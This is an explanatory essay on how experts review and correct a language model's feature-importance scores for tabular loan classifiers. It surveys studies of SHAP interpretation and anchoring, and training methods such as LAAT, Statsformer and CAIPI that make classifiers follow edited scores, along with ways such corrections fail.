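| Second reviewer | +3 | −8 | +10 | −6 | 0.65 | 72% |

Only the first reviewer's scores beat the 80 per cent that an observer gets by guessing the signs and ignoring the sizes.

The first reviewer also left debt ratio with the same score as utilisation, although its effect is a third as large. Lowering debt ratio's score to 3 would raise the similarity to 0.99. The reviewer may have missed the error in size because the test confirmed the score's sign.

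Ordinary software would have done better than either reviewer by rescaling the measured changes in log-odds to +10, −6.7, +3.3 and 0, which match the classifier exactly. Once good test results exist, an expert isn't needed to set the scores. The expert is more useful for asking why the classifier ignores employment length and whether the employment length records are any good.

The second reviewer may still be right about lending. Suppose actual defaults follow weights of 0.5, −0.8, 0.9 and −0.6. The second reviewer's scores then have a similarity of 0.99 with those weights, compared with 0.88 for the first reviewer's.

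### How often reviewers notice a fault

A search of recent preprints found no trial in which experts edited a language model's importance scores and researchers then checked the edits against a classifier. The available evidence comes from related tasks, mostly with data scientists as reviewers.

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a technology company a version of the Adult census table with planted faults. Each participant had a trained classifier, a tutorial, and charts of feature importance. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature and so can be read directly from its charts. The researchers asked a question about each fault and counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing it.

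| Issue | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| Three different labels for the same kind of federal job | 1 of 11 |
| Education stored in two columns | 3 of 11 |
| Weekly hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Some high earners' ages replaced with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Too few examples to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| Records from 1994 may not suit the present | 10 of 11 |

The last question nearly gave away the answer by asking whether a model trained on 1994 data would work well on current data. Few participants noticed the faults in the columns, though these are the faults a reviewer of importance scores most needs to find. Participants still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at an average of 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7.

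The replaced ages made the predictions spike at 38. One participant said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Another compared average ages in the data, found that they agreed with SHAP, and gave the highest confidence ratings. But this participant was checking the same altered records that the classifier had used, so the comparison could only confirm the pattern. To find the fault, participants had to ask how the ages had got into the table.

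Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but they rated the explanations about as reasonable and the model about as ready for use. Across both groups, roughly two-thirds of participants rated the model as ready, and only 2 per cent could accurately describe what the scores in the overall importance chart measured.

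Some participants invented their own reasons for a model's patterns, and a reviewer who can explain any pattern will rarely reject one. One participant approved of a model that predicted higher incomes for widowed people, reasoning that they are "more likely to inherit assets". A participant who saw the rearranged names also thought the result made sense.

More training doesn't clearly solve the problem. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists explore Titanic passenger records with SHAP. On ten multiple-choice questions, the novices got 80.9 per cent right and the experts 74.2. The groups were small and the standard deviations were about 17 points, so the standard error of the difference is about 7 points. The novices' lead could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the experts did better.

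Novices tended to treat SHAP as the truth, while experts formed hypotheses early, skimmed the charts and often fell back on their first impressions. Several experts blamed SHAP for odd results that came from the data or the model, and only two correctly told these problems apart. An expert who makes that mistake will change an accurate score and leave the fault in the data or the model uncorrected.

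Both studies are limited in an important way because their participants knew about data science rather than the subject of the table. Naqvi and colleagues' experts were also all 30 or younger. A loan officer reviewing the bank's own records would probably notice duplicate job labels more often, but might understand the scores less well.

### Anchoring and agreement

Reviewers who see the language model's score first may stay too close to it. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) called this anchoring in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*. In one experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at either 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65, even though they could see that the number came from a wheel. A language model's score looks much more informative, so it may well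 anchor reviewers at least as strongly.

People's trust in software can also change quickly. In the earlier research that Naqvi and colleagues review, people relied on an algorithm's advice unless they were confident in their own judgement, but stopped using it soon after seeing it make a mistake. A reviewer who finds one absurd score near the top of a list may start changing good ones further down.

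Independent ratings avoid anchoring and show how much experts agree before anyone influences them. *TabAgent* (2026) reports a small example from a system that replaces part of an AI agent with a tabular classifier. Three people with two to four years of experience with such agents ranked 15 to 25 features for each of five apps, without discussing them. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's *W*, was 0.76 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.68 to 0.83).

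That sounds higher than it is, because three unrelated rankings have an average *W* of about 0.33. With *m* people, the average rank correlation between two of them is

correlation = (*m* × *W* − 1) / (*m* − 1)

which gives (3 × 0.76 − 1)/2, or 0.64. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of three such rankings would correlate at about 0.84 with the average from another three people. Using three reviewers instead of one therefore makes the result much more repeatable.

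Repeatability doesn't make the ranking faithful. Three lung specialists would probably agree about asthma, and all three would misdescribe the pneumonia regression.

Approval from a larger group has the same weakness. In *LLM-based feature generation from text for interpretable machine learning* (2024), 41 students, academics and business professionals rated the relevance of features proposed by a language model and judged few irrelevant. Such a survey can catch absurd suggestions, but it tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

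Language models can also act as the reviewers. *LLM-FS-Agent* (2025) uses one prompt to have a model revise a feature's score using statistics about the column, a second to get one or two counterarguments and a rival score, and a third to settle the disagreement. The statistics may make the score describe the data better. But the first two prompts don't include any classifier's outputs, so the debate can't correct a mistake about what a particular classifier relies on.

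### What experts know about their own weights

A lender may want the scores to match how its best loan officers make decisions. If the lender asks them how heavily they weigh each feature, their answers can be wrong for much the same reasons as a language model's self-reports.

Psychologists have long studied how well experts can describe their own judgement. They have an expert judge many cases, estimate from those judgements how the expert used each piece of information, and compare the result with the expert's own account. *Analyzing the Expert Judge* (Slovic, 1968) applied the first part of this method to two stockbrokers, who rated the growth potential of stocks from 11 factors in standard financial reports. For both brokers, the effect of one factor often depended on the values of others. A list of 11 fixed weights therefore could not fully describe how such a judge decides, even if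 the judge is honest and self-aware.

Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed the research on both kinds of weight in 1971. They found that people repeatedly overestimated how much they relied on minor pieces of information and underestimated how much they relied on a few major ones. For example, a loan officer who claims to weigh ten features may base decisions on only two or three.

A mismatch between stated and estimated weights doesn't prove that people lack insight. The regression may have missed an interaction, or the question may have been unclear. If asked how "important" income is, someone could answer for lending in general, for their own decisions, or for the applicants they usually see. The prompts in the studies of language models on financial tables had the same ambiguity.

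The method can also show how consistent an expert is. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) describe splitting the variance of a person's judgements into a systematic part, which the available information explains, and an unsystematic remainder. If a regression explains 70 per cent of the variance in a loan officer's risk ratings, the other 30 per cent may be a mix of inconsistency and skill that a simple regression can't capture, as with the stockbrokers. Having the officer rate some applications twice would help separate the two.

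Doherty and colleagues also report that people learn complex tasks much better when shown their own estimated weights than when told only how each case turned out. Such feedback might help reviewers too. A loan officer who learns that employment length barely affects their own decisions may reconsider before insisting that it deserves a high score. But the research concerns people learning about their own judgements, and it is not yet known whether similar feedback about a classifier would improve reviewers' edits.

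### A trial with people and a language model

The closest recent experiment, in *Human-LLM Collaborative Feature Engineering for Tabular Learning* (Li, Bansal and colleagues, 2026), is about creating features rather than scoring them. A language model proposed new columns calculated from existing ones, such as debt divided by income. A second model estimated how much each proposal would improve a classifier's predictions, with a range for each estimate. The system provisionally chose the proposal whose range had the highest upper end, and sometimes asked a person to compare it with the next best.

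It asked only under two conditions:

- The upper end of the rival's range was above the lower end of the first choice's range, so the rival might really be better.
- The combined uncertainty about the two proposals was greater than a fixed cost of asking.

The system then treated the person's answer as evidence and updated its estimates, so it could still choose the other proposal if its earlier evidence was strong enough. This is a sensible way to use an expert who is well informed but sometimes wrong.

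Li and colleagues tested the system with 31 machine learning engineers, researchers and graduate students, using a table of data on airline passengers' satisfaction. One group directed the language model with written instructions. In a second group, the language model decided when to ask for a comparison, and in a third, the two conditions determined when to ask. The third group produced a significantly better classifier than the first (*p* = 0.011), and it finished faster and reported less mental effort than the other two. Li and colleagues report no significant difference in classifier performance between the second and third groups.

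The study can't show how much people's knowledge contributed, because it had no comparison group without people. The researchers did compare results with and without expert advice on 13 public and private tables, but GPT-4o played the expert. Its advice raised the average AUROC by only about 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points when GPT-4o also proposed the columns. In the study with people, the researchers first showed every participant SHAP scores for the original features to give them expertise in the task. Much of the participants' knowledge may therefore have come from measurements of a classifier.

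### Checking that reviewers understand the columns

Reviewers can correct a score only if they understand the column it describes. In *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) developed a short questionnaire to find columns that people don't understand. They collected ratings from 1,440 members of the public in English-speaking countries on nine features used in medicine, lending and hiring. The final version has eight statements for numerical columns and nine for categorical ones, each rated from 1 to 5.

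The statements fall into two groups. One is about what the column means, such as whether people can easily tell a high value from a low one. The other is about whether the column is important for the outcome and whether it should influence the outcome.

When experts review a classifier's scores, it is best to keep the two groups separate, because a low combined score could reflect either confusion or a well-founded objection. The groups are correlated, at 0.48 for numerical columns and 0.71 for categorical ones in the sample used to confirm the scale, so people who say they understand a column also tend to approve of it. But a doctor can understand the asthma column and still object to how the pneumonia regression uses it.

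The scale has two other limits for this purpose. A reviewer needs to know how a change in the feature's value would affect the outcome to judge whether a score's sign is right. Early drafts of the scale asked about this, but the final version doesn't. The scale also measures what people believe they understand, which may differ from what they do understand, and Kaur and colleagues' participants were confident too. A lender can add a simple test by asking reviewers what the highest value in each column means and checking their answers against the documentation.

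### A review protocol

The following procedure is a proposal based on these findings. It has not been proven to work, so a lender that adopts it should also measure whether it helps.

1. **Rate blind.** Write down whether the scores describe the world or the classifier. At least two reviewers then give each column a sign and a rough size, before seeing the language model's scores or each other's. They leave a column blank if they don't understand it.
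2. **Show the test results.** Give reviewers the language model's scores next to the classifier's measured responses, including the joint effect of overlapping columns. Spend their time on the columns where the scores, the tests and the blind ratings disagree.
3. **Log the reasons.** For every edit, record the old score, the new one, and whether the evidence was a test, the documentation or a belief. If the scores describe the classifier, a belief alone can't justify an edit. It goes on a separate list of possible faults in the classifier or its data.
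4. **Retest on fresh rows.** Check the edited scores on applications that played no part in the review, and compare them with both the original scores and scores that software computes directly from the test results.

Reviewers have to make the blind ratings themselves, because asking a chatbot for a first opinion brings back the influence that blind rating is meant to remove. Naqvi and colleagues discarded their first round of recruits after discovering that most knew less than their test scores suggested and were using generative AI during the study.

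Independent reviews also make it possible to estimate how many errors everyone missed. Suppose one reviewer finds eight errors, another finds six, and four of these are the same. Ecologists use the overlap between two such samples to estimate the size of animal populations:

estimated total = 8 × 6 / 4 = 12

The reviewers found ten different errors between them, so the formula gives an estimate of about two remaining. It assumes that every error is equally easy to find, but both reviewers will tend to miss the same difficult ones, so the true number remaining is probably higher.

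The lender can also test the reviewers by swapping the names of two columns in some of the lists, as Kaur and colleagues did on a larger scale, and counting how many swaps the reviewers report. If they miss most of the swaps, their approval of the other scores is weak evidence that those scores are correct. The lender must undo the swaps before anyone uses the lists.

Logging reasons takes time but makes the review easier to check. Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman, in *Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making*, relay the argument that having investment analysts turn vague opinions into explicit quantities makes their thinking visible. In a review of a loan classifier, a colleague can repeat the test if the entry reads "employment length from −6 to 0, no change in output on 50 applications" rather than "seems too high".

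The retest needs new rows because many classifiers weigh features differently for different applicants. A reviewer who has studied 20 applications may produce scores that fit those 20 and few others. If the edits fail and the reviewer tries again, the next test also needs new rows.

The number of applications needed depends on how small an improvement the lender wants to detect. With separate samples of 200 changed applications for each set of scores, the difference between 77 and 88 per cent correct predictions is nearly three standard errors, which is fairly clear evidence of an improvement. Detecting an improvement of two percentage points would require several thousand applications. Testing both sets on the same applications usually reduces these numbers, because neither set can then get easier cases.

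## Training the classifier to follow edited scores

When a score and a classifier disagree, a lender can also keep the score and change the classifier. This makes sense if the score is meant to describe the world and does so better than the training records. For example, a new lender may have only 20 finished loans. The pneumonia records reflected how hospitals had treated asthmatics as well as how ill the asthmatics were.

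Attribution regularisation adds a penalty during training that grows as the classifier's measured importances move away from a chosen set of scores, which can be the edited ones. If the training works, the scores faithfully describe the new classifier, even if they were wrong about the old one.

### How LAAT works

Vukadin, Šilić and Delač (2025), in *Large Language Models as Attribution Regularizers for Efficient Model Training*, get the scores from a language model. They call their method LAAT, for Large Language Model Attribution Aligned Training. It has three steps:

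1. **Ask for scores.** The prompt describes the task and the columns but contains no rows. It tells the language model to reason step by step and give each column a whole number from −10 to 10, where a positive number means that a higher value makes the outcome more likely. A categorical column gets one score per category.
2. **Average them.** The researchers repeat the prompt five times, use a second language model to extract the numbers, and take the mean. In their tests, more than four or five repeats brought little further benefit.
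3. **Train the classifier.** They minimise an ordinary prediction loss plus a penalty for disagreeing with the scores.

For each training row, the loss is

loss = cross-entropy + γ × mean squared difference between the normalised input gradient and the normalised scores

and training minimises its average over the rows. Cross-entropy is the standard measure of error for predicted probabilities. The input gradient lists how fast the classifier's output changes as each feature rises. Normalising a list means dividing it by the square root of its sum of squares, so that only the signs and proportions matter. The number γ sets the strength of the penalty, and Vukadin and colleagues use 100.

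For logistic regression, the penalty has a simple meaning. If *p* is the predicted probability and *w* the list of weights, the gradient of *p* is

gradient = *p*(1 − *p*) × *w*

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) varies between applicants, but it is always positive, so it cancels when the gradient is normalised. The normalised gradient is therefore the normalised list of coefficients, which is the same for every applicant. The penalty compares the scores directly with the coefficients, and anyone can check how closely the classifier follows the scores by reading the coefficients, without a separate explanation method.

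### The penalty in the loan example

Suppose the lender applies LAAT to the invented loan classifier, using the language model's scores of +5, −8, +9 and −6.

| Feature | Normalised weight | Normalised score | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit utilisation | 0.802 | 0.348 | 0.206 |
| Income | −0.535 | −0.557 | 0.001 |
| Debt ratio | 0.267 | 0.627 | 0.129 |
| Employment length | 0 | −0.418 | 0.175 |

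The mean of the last column is 0.128, so with γ = 100 the penalty is 12.8, much larger than the prediction loss. If half of all applicants default, and defaults follow the classifier's weights exactly, its average cross-entropy is about 0.48. Making the weights proportional to the scores would raise the cross-entropy to about 0.58 but remove the whole penalty, so training ends with weights very close to 0.38, −0.61, 0.69 and −0.46. The classifier used to ignore employment length and now relies on it more than on utilisation.

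The score of −6 for employment length, which was wrong for the old classifier, is correct for the new one. Whether the new classifier is more accurate depends on which weights defaults actually follow. If they follow the old weights, the training lowers accuracy from about 77 to 69 per cent. If they follow the second lender's weights of 0.5, −0.8, 0.9 and −0.6, it raises accuracy from about 66 to 73 per cent.

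This changes which reviewer's edits are useful. The reviewer who relied on test results moved the scores towards the existing classifier, which cuts the penalty to 3.8. Training on those scores would mostly reproduce that classifier. The penalty rises to 17.6 with the edits from the reviewer who relied on years of watching borrowers, because they moved the scores away from the classifier. LAAT can use such edits if the reviewer is right about borrowers. A lender that plans to retrain should therefore ask its loan officers about borrowers and keep the classifier's test results out of the scores.

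The loss is an average over rows, so collecting more rows doesn't weaken the penalty. A lender with a million loans would end up with almost the same weights as above unless it lowered γ, although a million loans are much better evidence than five replies from a language model. The penalty is an average over columns, so γ = 100 has less effect on a table with more columns. A mismatch that gives a penalty of 12.8 with four columns would give only 0.56 with 91.

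### Results with very few training rows

Vukadin and colleagues tested LAAT on ten public tabular datasets, training on 1, 5 or 10 examples of each class and testing on the rest. They repeated each experiment 20 times. This table shows the AUROC averaged over the ten datasets. TabPFN, included for comparison, is a neural network trained in advance on millions of synthetic datasets.

| Method | 1 per class | 5 per class | 10 per class |
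|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression alone | 0.547 | 0.653 | 0.695 |
| TabPFN | 0.588 | 0.670 | 0.721 |
| Logistic regression, Llama 3.3 70B scores | 0.694 | 0.726 | 0.731 |
| Logistic regression, Gemini 2.0 Flash scores | 0.721 | 0.762 | 0.768 |
| Logistic regression, GPT-4o-mini scores | 0.724 | 0.755 | 0.760 |

The scores help when there is almost no data. Logistic regression with Gemini's scores significantly beat plain logistic regression in 28 of the 30 combinations of table and sample size. Some version of LAAT was also best or joint best in 28 of the 30, but this is weaker evidence because the comparison included six versions of LAAT. Memorisation may have helped on some tables, such as the Adult census data.

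The benefit shrinks quickly with more training data. With GPT-4o-mini's scores, it falls from 0.18 with one example per class to 0.07 with ten. Plain logistic regression keeps improving, while LAAT hardly changes after five examples per class.

One would expect this if the penalty fixes the proportions of the weights and the data determine only their overall size and the intercept. Neither affects how the classifier ranks people, so neither affects its AUROC. The variation between runs fits this explanation. On one of the diabetes tables, with ten examples per class, the AUROC of plain logistic regression had a standard deviation of 0.079 across the 20 runs. With GPT-4o-mini's scores, the standard deviation was 0.004, so the choice of training patients made almost no difference to the AUROC.

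The study lacks an obvious baseline, using the averaged scores as the weights without any training. This would probably have done about as well on many of these tables. The Adult table looks like an exception, since the AUROC with Gemini's scores rose from 0.670 to 0.852 as examples were added. The table is wide because it has many categories, and this weakens the penalty.

The researchers also trained a small neural network with the same penalty. If a network's gradient points in the same direction for every row, its output can depend only on one weighted sum of the features, so it ranks people exactly as a logistic regression with those weights would. With GPT-4o-mini's scores and ten examples per class, the network's AUROC was within 0.01 of the logistic regression's on nine of the ten tables. The penalty removed most of the reason for using a network, because a network whose gradient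 direction is fixed can't learn that very low and very high blood pressure are both dangerous, or that debt matters more for people with low incomes.

### When the scores made the classifier worse

One of the ten tables records electricity prices in New South Wales, and the task is to predict whether the price will go up. These are the AUROCs for logistic regression:

| Scores used | 1 per class | 5 per class | 10 per class |
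|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.515 | 0.652 | 0.726 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.655 | 0.676 | 0.674 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.668 | 0.683 | 0.684 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.733 | 0.749 | 0.741 |

All three sets of scores helped when the classifier had one example per class, but with ten per class, Llama's and Gemini's scores made it worse. The twenty rows of data were already a better guide than those scores, and the penalty kept the classifier from using the data. GPT-4o-mini's scores still gave a small advantage, which might well disappear with a few more rows.

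A user could not have predicted from the language models themselves which scores to choose. Averaged over all ten tables, Gemini's scores were the best at this sample size, and GPT-4o-mini is a small, cheap model. Current language models probably know more about electricity markets than any of these three, but their scores would still limit how well the classifier could perform if γ stayed at 100.

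### Misleading training records

Vukadin and colleagues also tested LAAT on seven medical tables after deliberately biasing the training data and leaving the test data unchanged. From one diabetes table, they removed every woman with diabetes and every man without it, so that sex predicted the disease perfectly. From another, they removed everyone under 50 who had diabetes.

Plain logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.64 on the seven tables. It averaged 0.74 with Gemini's scores and 0.72 with each of the other two sets. The researchers report that LAAT's margin exceeded 20 percentage points in some cases, but only against the weaker conventional methods. Its largest margin over the best conventional method on a table was 18 points. On a body fat table, the scores didn't help logistic regression, and the results varied widely between runs.

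On the table where sex predicted diabetes, Gemini's scores raised the AUROC of logistic regression from 0.622 to 0.790. With ten unbiased examples per class, the same scores gave 0.785. LAAT performed about equally well with badly biased data and a small sample of good data because it learned little from either. This limited use of the training data protects it from misleading records, but also stopped it from learning about electricity prices.

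Dropping the sex column would be simpler in that case. The researchers respond that many real biases involve a feature that matters somewhat, but less than the records suggest. A penalty can, at least in principle, reduce such a feature's weight without removing it. The pneumonia records contain a broadly similar bias, and a strong penalty based on a positive score for asthma would reverse the regression's negative weight.

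### Why better accuracy doesn't vouch for each score

To see how good the scores have to be, Vukadin and colleagues mixed GPT-4o-mini's scores with random whole numbers from −10 to 10:

noisy score = (1 − ε) × original score + ε × random number

On average, LAAT still beat the same classifiers without scores at ε = 0.6, when the random numbers had more weight than the originals.

Training on noisy scores can improve the classifier. That is useful to anyone who only wants accuracy, but it makes an accurate classifier weak evidence for any particular score. At ε = 0.6, a score of −6 becomes positive whenever the random number is 5 or more, which happens in 6 of 21 cases. Training on the whole set would still help, even though more than a quarter of such scores would have the wrong sign.

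In the loan example, suppose defaults follow the original classifier's weights, and the scores are exactly right for utilisation, income and debt ratio but include the baseless −6 for employment length. A classifier that follows these scores gets about 74 per cent of applicants right, compared with 77 per cent if employment length has a score of zero. Plain logistic regression trained on only a few rows could easily do worse than 74 per cent. The lender would then see an improvement and might conclude that the scores were sound, even though the classifier penalised every applicant with a short career for no reason.

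Vukadin and colleagues suggest that experts could improve the results further by refining the scores in a chat interface before training, but they didn't test this. A trial would probably need to be large, because their noise test suggests that correcting one bad score may change accuracy very little. If each classifier were tested on a separate sample, each sample would need roughly 3,200 loans to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain from 74 to 77 per cent. The trial should also include scores that the experts wrote from scratch, to show whether the language model had contributed anything.

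### Letting the data decide how far to trust the scores

A 2026 method called Statsformer deals with the electricity problem by checking the scores against the data. Zhang, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust LLM Priors*, train several kinds of classifier, each with and without help from a language model's scores. In the LASSO, for example, the penalty on a feature's weight is multiplied by

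(score + a small constant)^(−α)

With α = 0, all features get the same penalty, so the scores have no effect. With α = 1, a feature that scores 0.3 gets about three times the penalty of one that scores 0.9. For tree-based methods, the scores change how often each feature is considered during training.

The researchers then split the training data into parts and have every version predict rows it wasn't trained on. The final classifier is a weighted average of the versions, with weights chosen to make these predictions as good as possible. If the scores are useless, the versions that ignore them should get most of the weight. Zhang and colleagues prove that, apart from statistical error, this classifier is no worse than the best weighted average of the versions, including averages that ignore the scores. When they inverted the scores so that irrelevant features looked important, Statsformer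 did about as well as the same method without scores.

The gains were mostly modest on ordinary tables. Using the scores reduced the gap between the classifier's AUROC and a perfect 1 by about 3 per cent on the German credit table, and by 45 per cent on a leukaemia table with 1,000 gene measurements for only 189 patients. The researchers also simulated perfect scores, taken from the true weights. These raised the median AUROC by more than 0.1 when there were far more columns than rows, but by almost nothing with 500 rows and 30 columns. A bank with thousands of past loans and a few dozen columns therefore has little accuracy to gain from better scores, including edited ones.

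Statsformer's scores have no sign, so it can't correct a feature that has the wrong direction, such as asthma. Its safeguard also depends on trustworthy records. If every man in the training data has diabetes and no woman does, the held-out rows have the same pattern, so validation would favour the versions that rely on sex and reject good scores that contradict the pattern. LAAT does well on such data because it doesn't check its scores against the records. A lender has to decide whether the scores or the records are less reliable, and the only reliable way to find out is to use a clean set of test loans.

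### Earlier methods, and who made the corrections

LAAT's penalty is based on *Right for the Right Reasons* by Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017). For each training row, they marked the features that should not matter, without numerical scores, and penalised the squared gradient for those features. They chose not to require large gradients for the relevant features because a good classifier's output may barely change with those features when a row is far from the cut-off.

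In one test on tabular data, they added measurements of iris flowers to records of breast tumours, so that these measurements helped predict the diagnosis. A neural network reached 92 per cent accuracy, but only 81 per cent when they removed the flower columns from the test data. After training with the penalty, the network was almost equally accurate with and without those columns.

Ross and colleagues also recommend setting the strength of the penalty so that the penalty and the prediction loss are about equal. Accuracy on held-out rows is a poor guide to the right strength, because those rows usually contain the same misleading pattern. They report that a network with far too strong a penalty does no better than random guessing. If training starts from the existing loan classifier, their rule gives a γ of about 4. LAAT's results were best at around 100 and got substantially worse above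 250, though its penalty is defined differently.

The researchers chose all the marks themselves, knowing which columns they had planted. Explanatory interactive learning is meant to get such corrections from users. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) describes a version called CAIPI, which shows the user the classifier's prediction for a case with a LIME explanation. If the prediction is right but the explanation includes an irrelevant feature, the user marks that feature. CAIPI then makes copies of the case with the marked feature changed at random and the label unchanged, and adds them to the training data.

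For a loan, this would mean copying an application several times, changing the employment length but keeping the outcome. A classifier that relies on employment length would then make more errors in training. The method works for any type of classifier, including decision trees, for which gradients are useless. In a test on clothing photographs with a misleading patch in one corner, adding one altered copy per image raised a network's accuracy from 48 to 82 per cent.

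CAIPI's corrections also came from a simulation, which marked every irrelevant feature and never made a mistake. The 17 students in Teso and Kersting's study only watched a classifier learn and said whether they thought it had found the right rule. Without explanations, 35 per cent thought it had, compared with 65 per cent when the explanations converged on the right rule and 12 per cent when they didn't. The study shows that explanations affect trust, but not how good people's corrections are.

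CAIPI lets users say only that a feature is irrelevant. *Increasing Performance And Sample Efficiency With Model-agnostic Interactive Feature Attributions* (2023) extends this so that users can correct the score of every feature, which is closer to what a reviewer of LAAT's scores would do.

### Editing the classifier by hand

Experts can directly edit some simple classifiers, such as generalised additive models, where they can redraw the curve for one feature without changing the others. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool for making these edits. It shows how each edit changes accuracy and which groups of people the edit affects, and it keeps a record so that users can undo any change.

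The team, which included physicians, used the tool on a model trained on 14,199 pneumonia patients. The model's risk estimate dropped sharply for patients over 100, perhaps because people who live that long are hardy, or perhaps because of a handful of unusual cases. The team raised the estimate for these patients to match that for slightly younger ones. This lowered accuracy by 0.0004, or two patients in the 5,000 used for checking. The tool showed that the edit mostly affected women. The team then removed the effect of asthma, so that the model treats asthmatics as average. They called this edit conservative, since asthma may well raise the risk.

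The physicians knew the subject and made these corrections with little effort, but the study doesn't establish that the corrections improved the model. The small loss of accuracy doesn't show whether they did, because the records used for checking contain the same treatment patterns that the physicians wanted to remove. A proper test would need patients whose treatment didn't depend on having asthma.

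*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes a more thorough repair for the asthma problem, which is to add a column for how aggressively doctors treated each patient and retrain the model. The model goes wrong because the records lack this column. With it, asthma by itself would probably appear as a risk factor. When such data exists, this is better than any edit to a score or a curve, because it removes the cause of the error.

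Experts can also disagree about whether a pattern needs correcting. Wang and colleagues had seven data scientists try GAM Changer on a model of LendingClub loans. The model's predicted chance of repayment rises as the debt-to-income ratio goes from 0 to 3 per cent, then levels off and later falls. Five participants thought the rise made sense, because people with no debt may have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five flattened it anyway, one because the other columns already covered experience and one to avoid penalising people for having no debt. Another wouldn't change it without asking a finance expert.

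Some participants already edited models at work so that explanations to refused applicants would make sense, because a strange pattern is hard to defend on the phone. Changing the classifier to suit the explanation makes the explanation both plausible and faithful. This may be good for applicants, but it can also remove true patterns because they are hard to explain. One participant worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

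The closest tests of letting ordinary people change importance scores come from studies of fairness. In *Human-in-the-loop Fairness* (2023), members of the public marked loan decisions as fair or unfair and adjusted the feature weights of an XGBoost classifier to match their views. *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (2022) reports that, across all users, such changes made a model fairer as measured by disparate impact, which compares how often different groups get a good outcome. Some people's changes made it less fair, and the paper calls for ways to screen out bad suggestions. Neither study shows whether the edited weights predicted repayment more accurately.

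### Ways the correction can fail

**Other columns can carry the same signal.** *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) explains that removing a protected attribute such as gender doesn't make a classifier fair, because other columns, or combinations of them, often reveal it. The same applies to any feature that a reviewer tells a classifier to ignore.

Suppose defaults follow the second lender's weights, −0.8 for income and −0.6 for employment length, and the two features have a correlation of 0.6. If a reviewer forbids the use of employment length and the lender retrains the classifier, the weight for income changes from −0.8 to about −1.1. Applicants with short careers still face part of the disadvantage because they tend to have lower incomes, even though the score for employment length is exactly zero.

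A penalty on the forbidden columns alone, like the one Ross and colleagues use, doesn't prevent this. LAAT makes it harder because it also fixes income's share of the total. But a language model may give a high score to a proxy such as postcode because postcode does predict default, and LAAT would then train the classifier to rely on it. To detect this, the lender has to compare outcomes between groups as well as check the scores.

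**The classifier's gradients can match the edited scores even when its behaviour doesn't.** A gradient describes only very small changes. Suppose a neural network's estimate of an applicant's risk drops sharply at two and a half years of employment and is otherwise unaffected by employment length. If the records store whole years, the gradient for employment length is zero on every row, which satisfies the penalty, but the estimated risk still drops when an applicant goes from two years to three. The same problem can occur with columns that contain only 0 or 1.

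Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, using a small network with two features, one of which the network was supposed to ignore. The gradient for that feature was almost zero at every training point, but the boundary between the classes curved between those points, so the network still used the feature. Only a strong extra penalty on the network's weights straightened the boundary, and making a network that smooth can reduce its accuracy.

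Heo and colleagues recommend changing the irrelevant features during training and requiring correct predictions on the changed rows. Combining this with a gradient penalty cut the error rate by 20 to 90 per cent compared with the best earlier method. Without the penalty, the method works poorly when many features are irrelevant, because the training can't cover every combination of changes.

Logistic regression doesn't have this problem, because its gradient always points in the same direction. This is a good reason to use LAAT with a simple classifier.

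**The classifier can learn to match its targets under one explanation method but not others.** Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained text classifiers to judge reviews while matching the words that people had marked as relevant. They measured the match using attention weights, which show how strongly the network's top layer draws on each word. Training raised the match from 36 to 79 on a scale where 100 is perfect. When they used five other methods, the match barely changed for four and rose only slightly for the fifth. The classifiers still relied on much the same words, but the top layer's attention weights no longer showed this.

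A stricter version of the training, using methods that cover the whole network, did change what the classifier relied on, but it also made the classifier worse. On film reviews from a different source, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances the classes) fell from 91 to 76 in the worst case. People's idea of which words should matter was too narrow for the task.

A lender that retrains a neural network should therefore never judge the result with the measure it used in the penalty. Changing the inputs of real applications is a better test, as long as the changes are large enough to cross any jumps in the network's output, such as the one between two and three years in a job.
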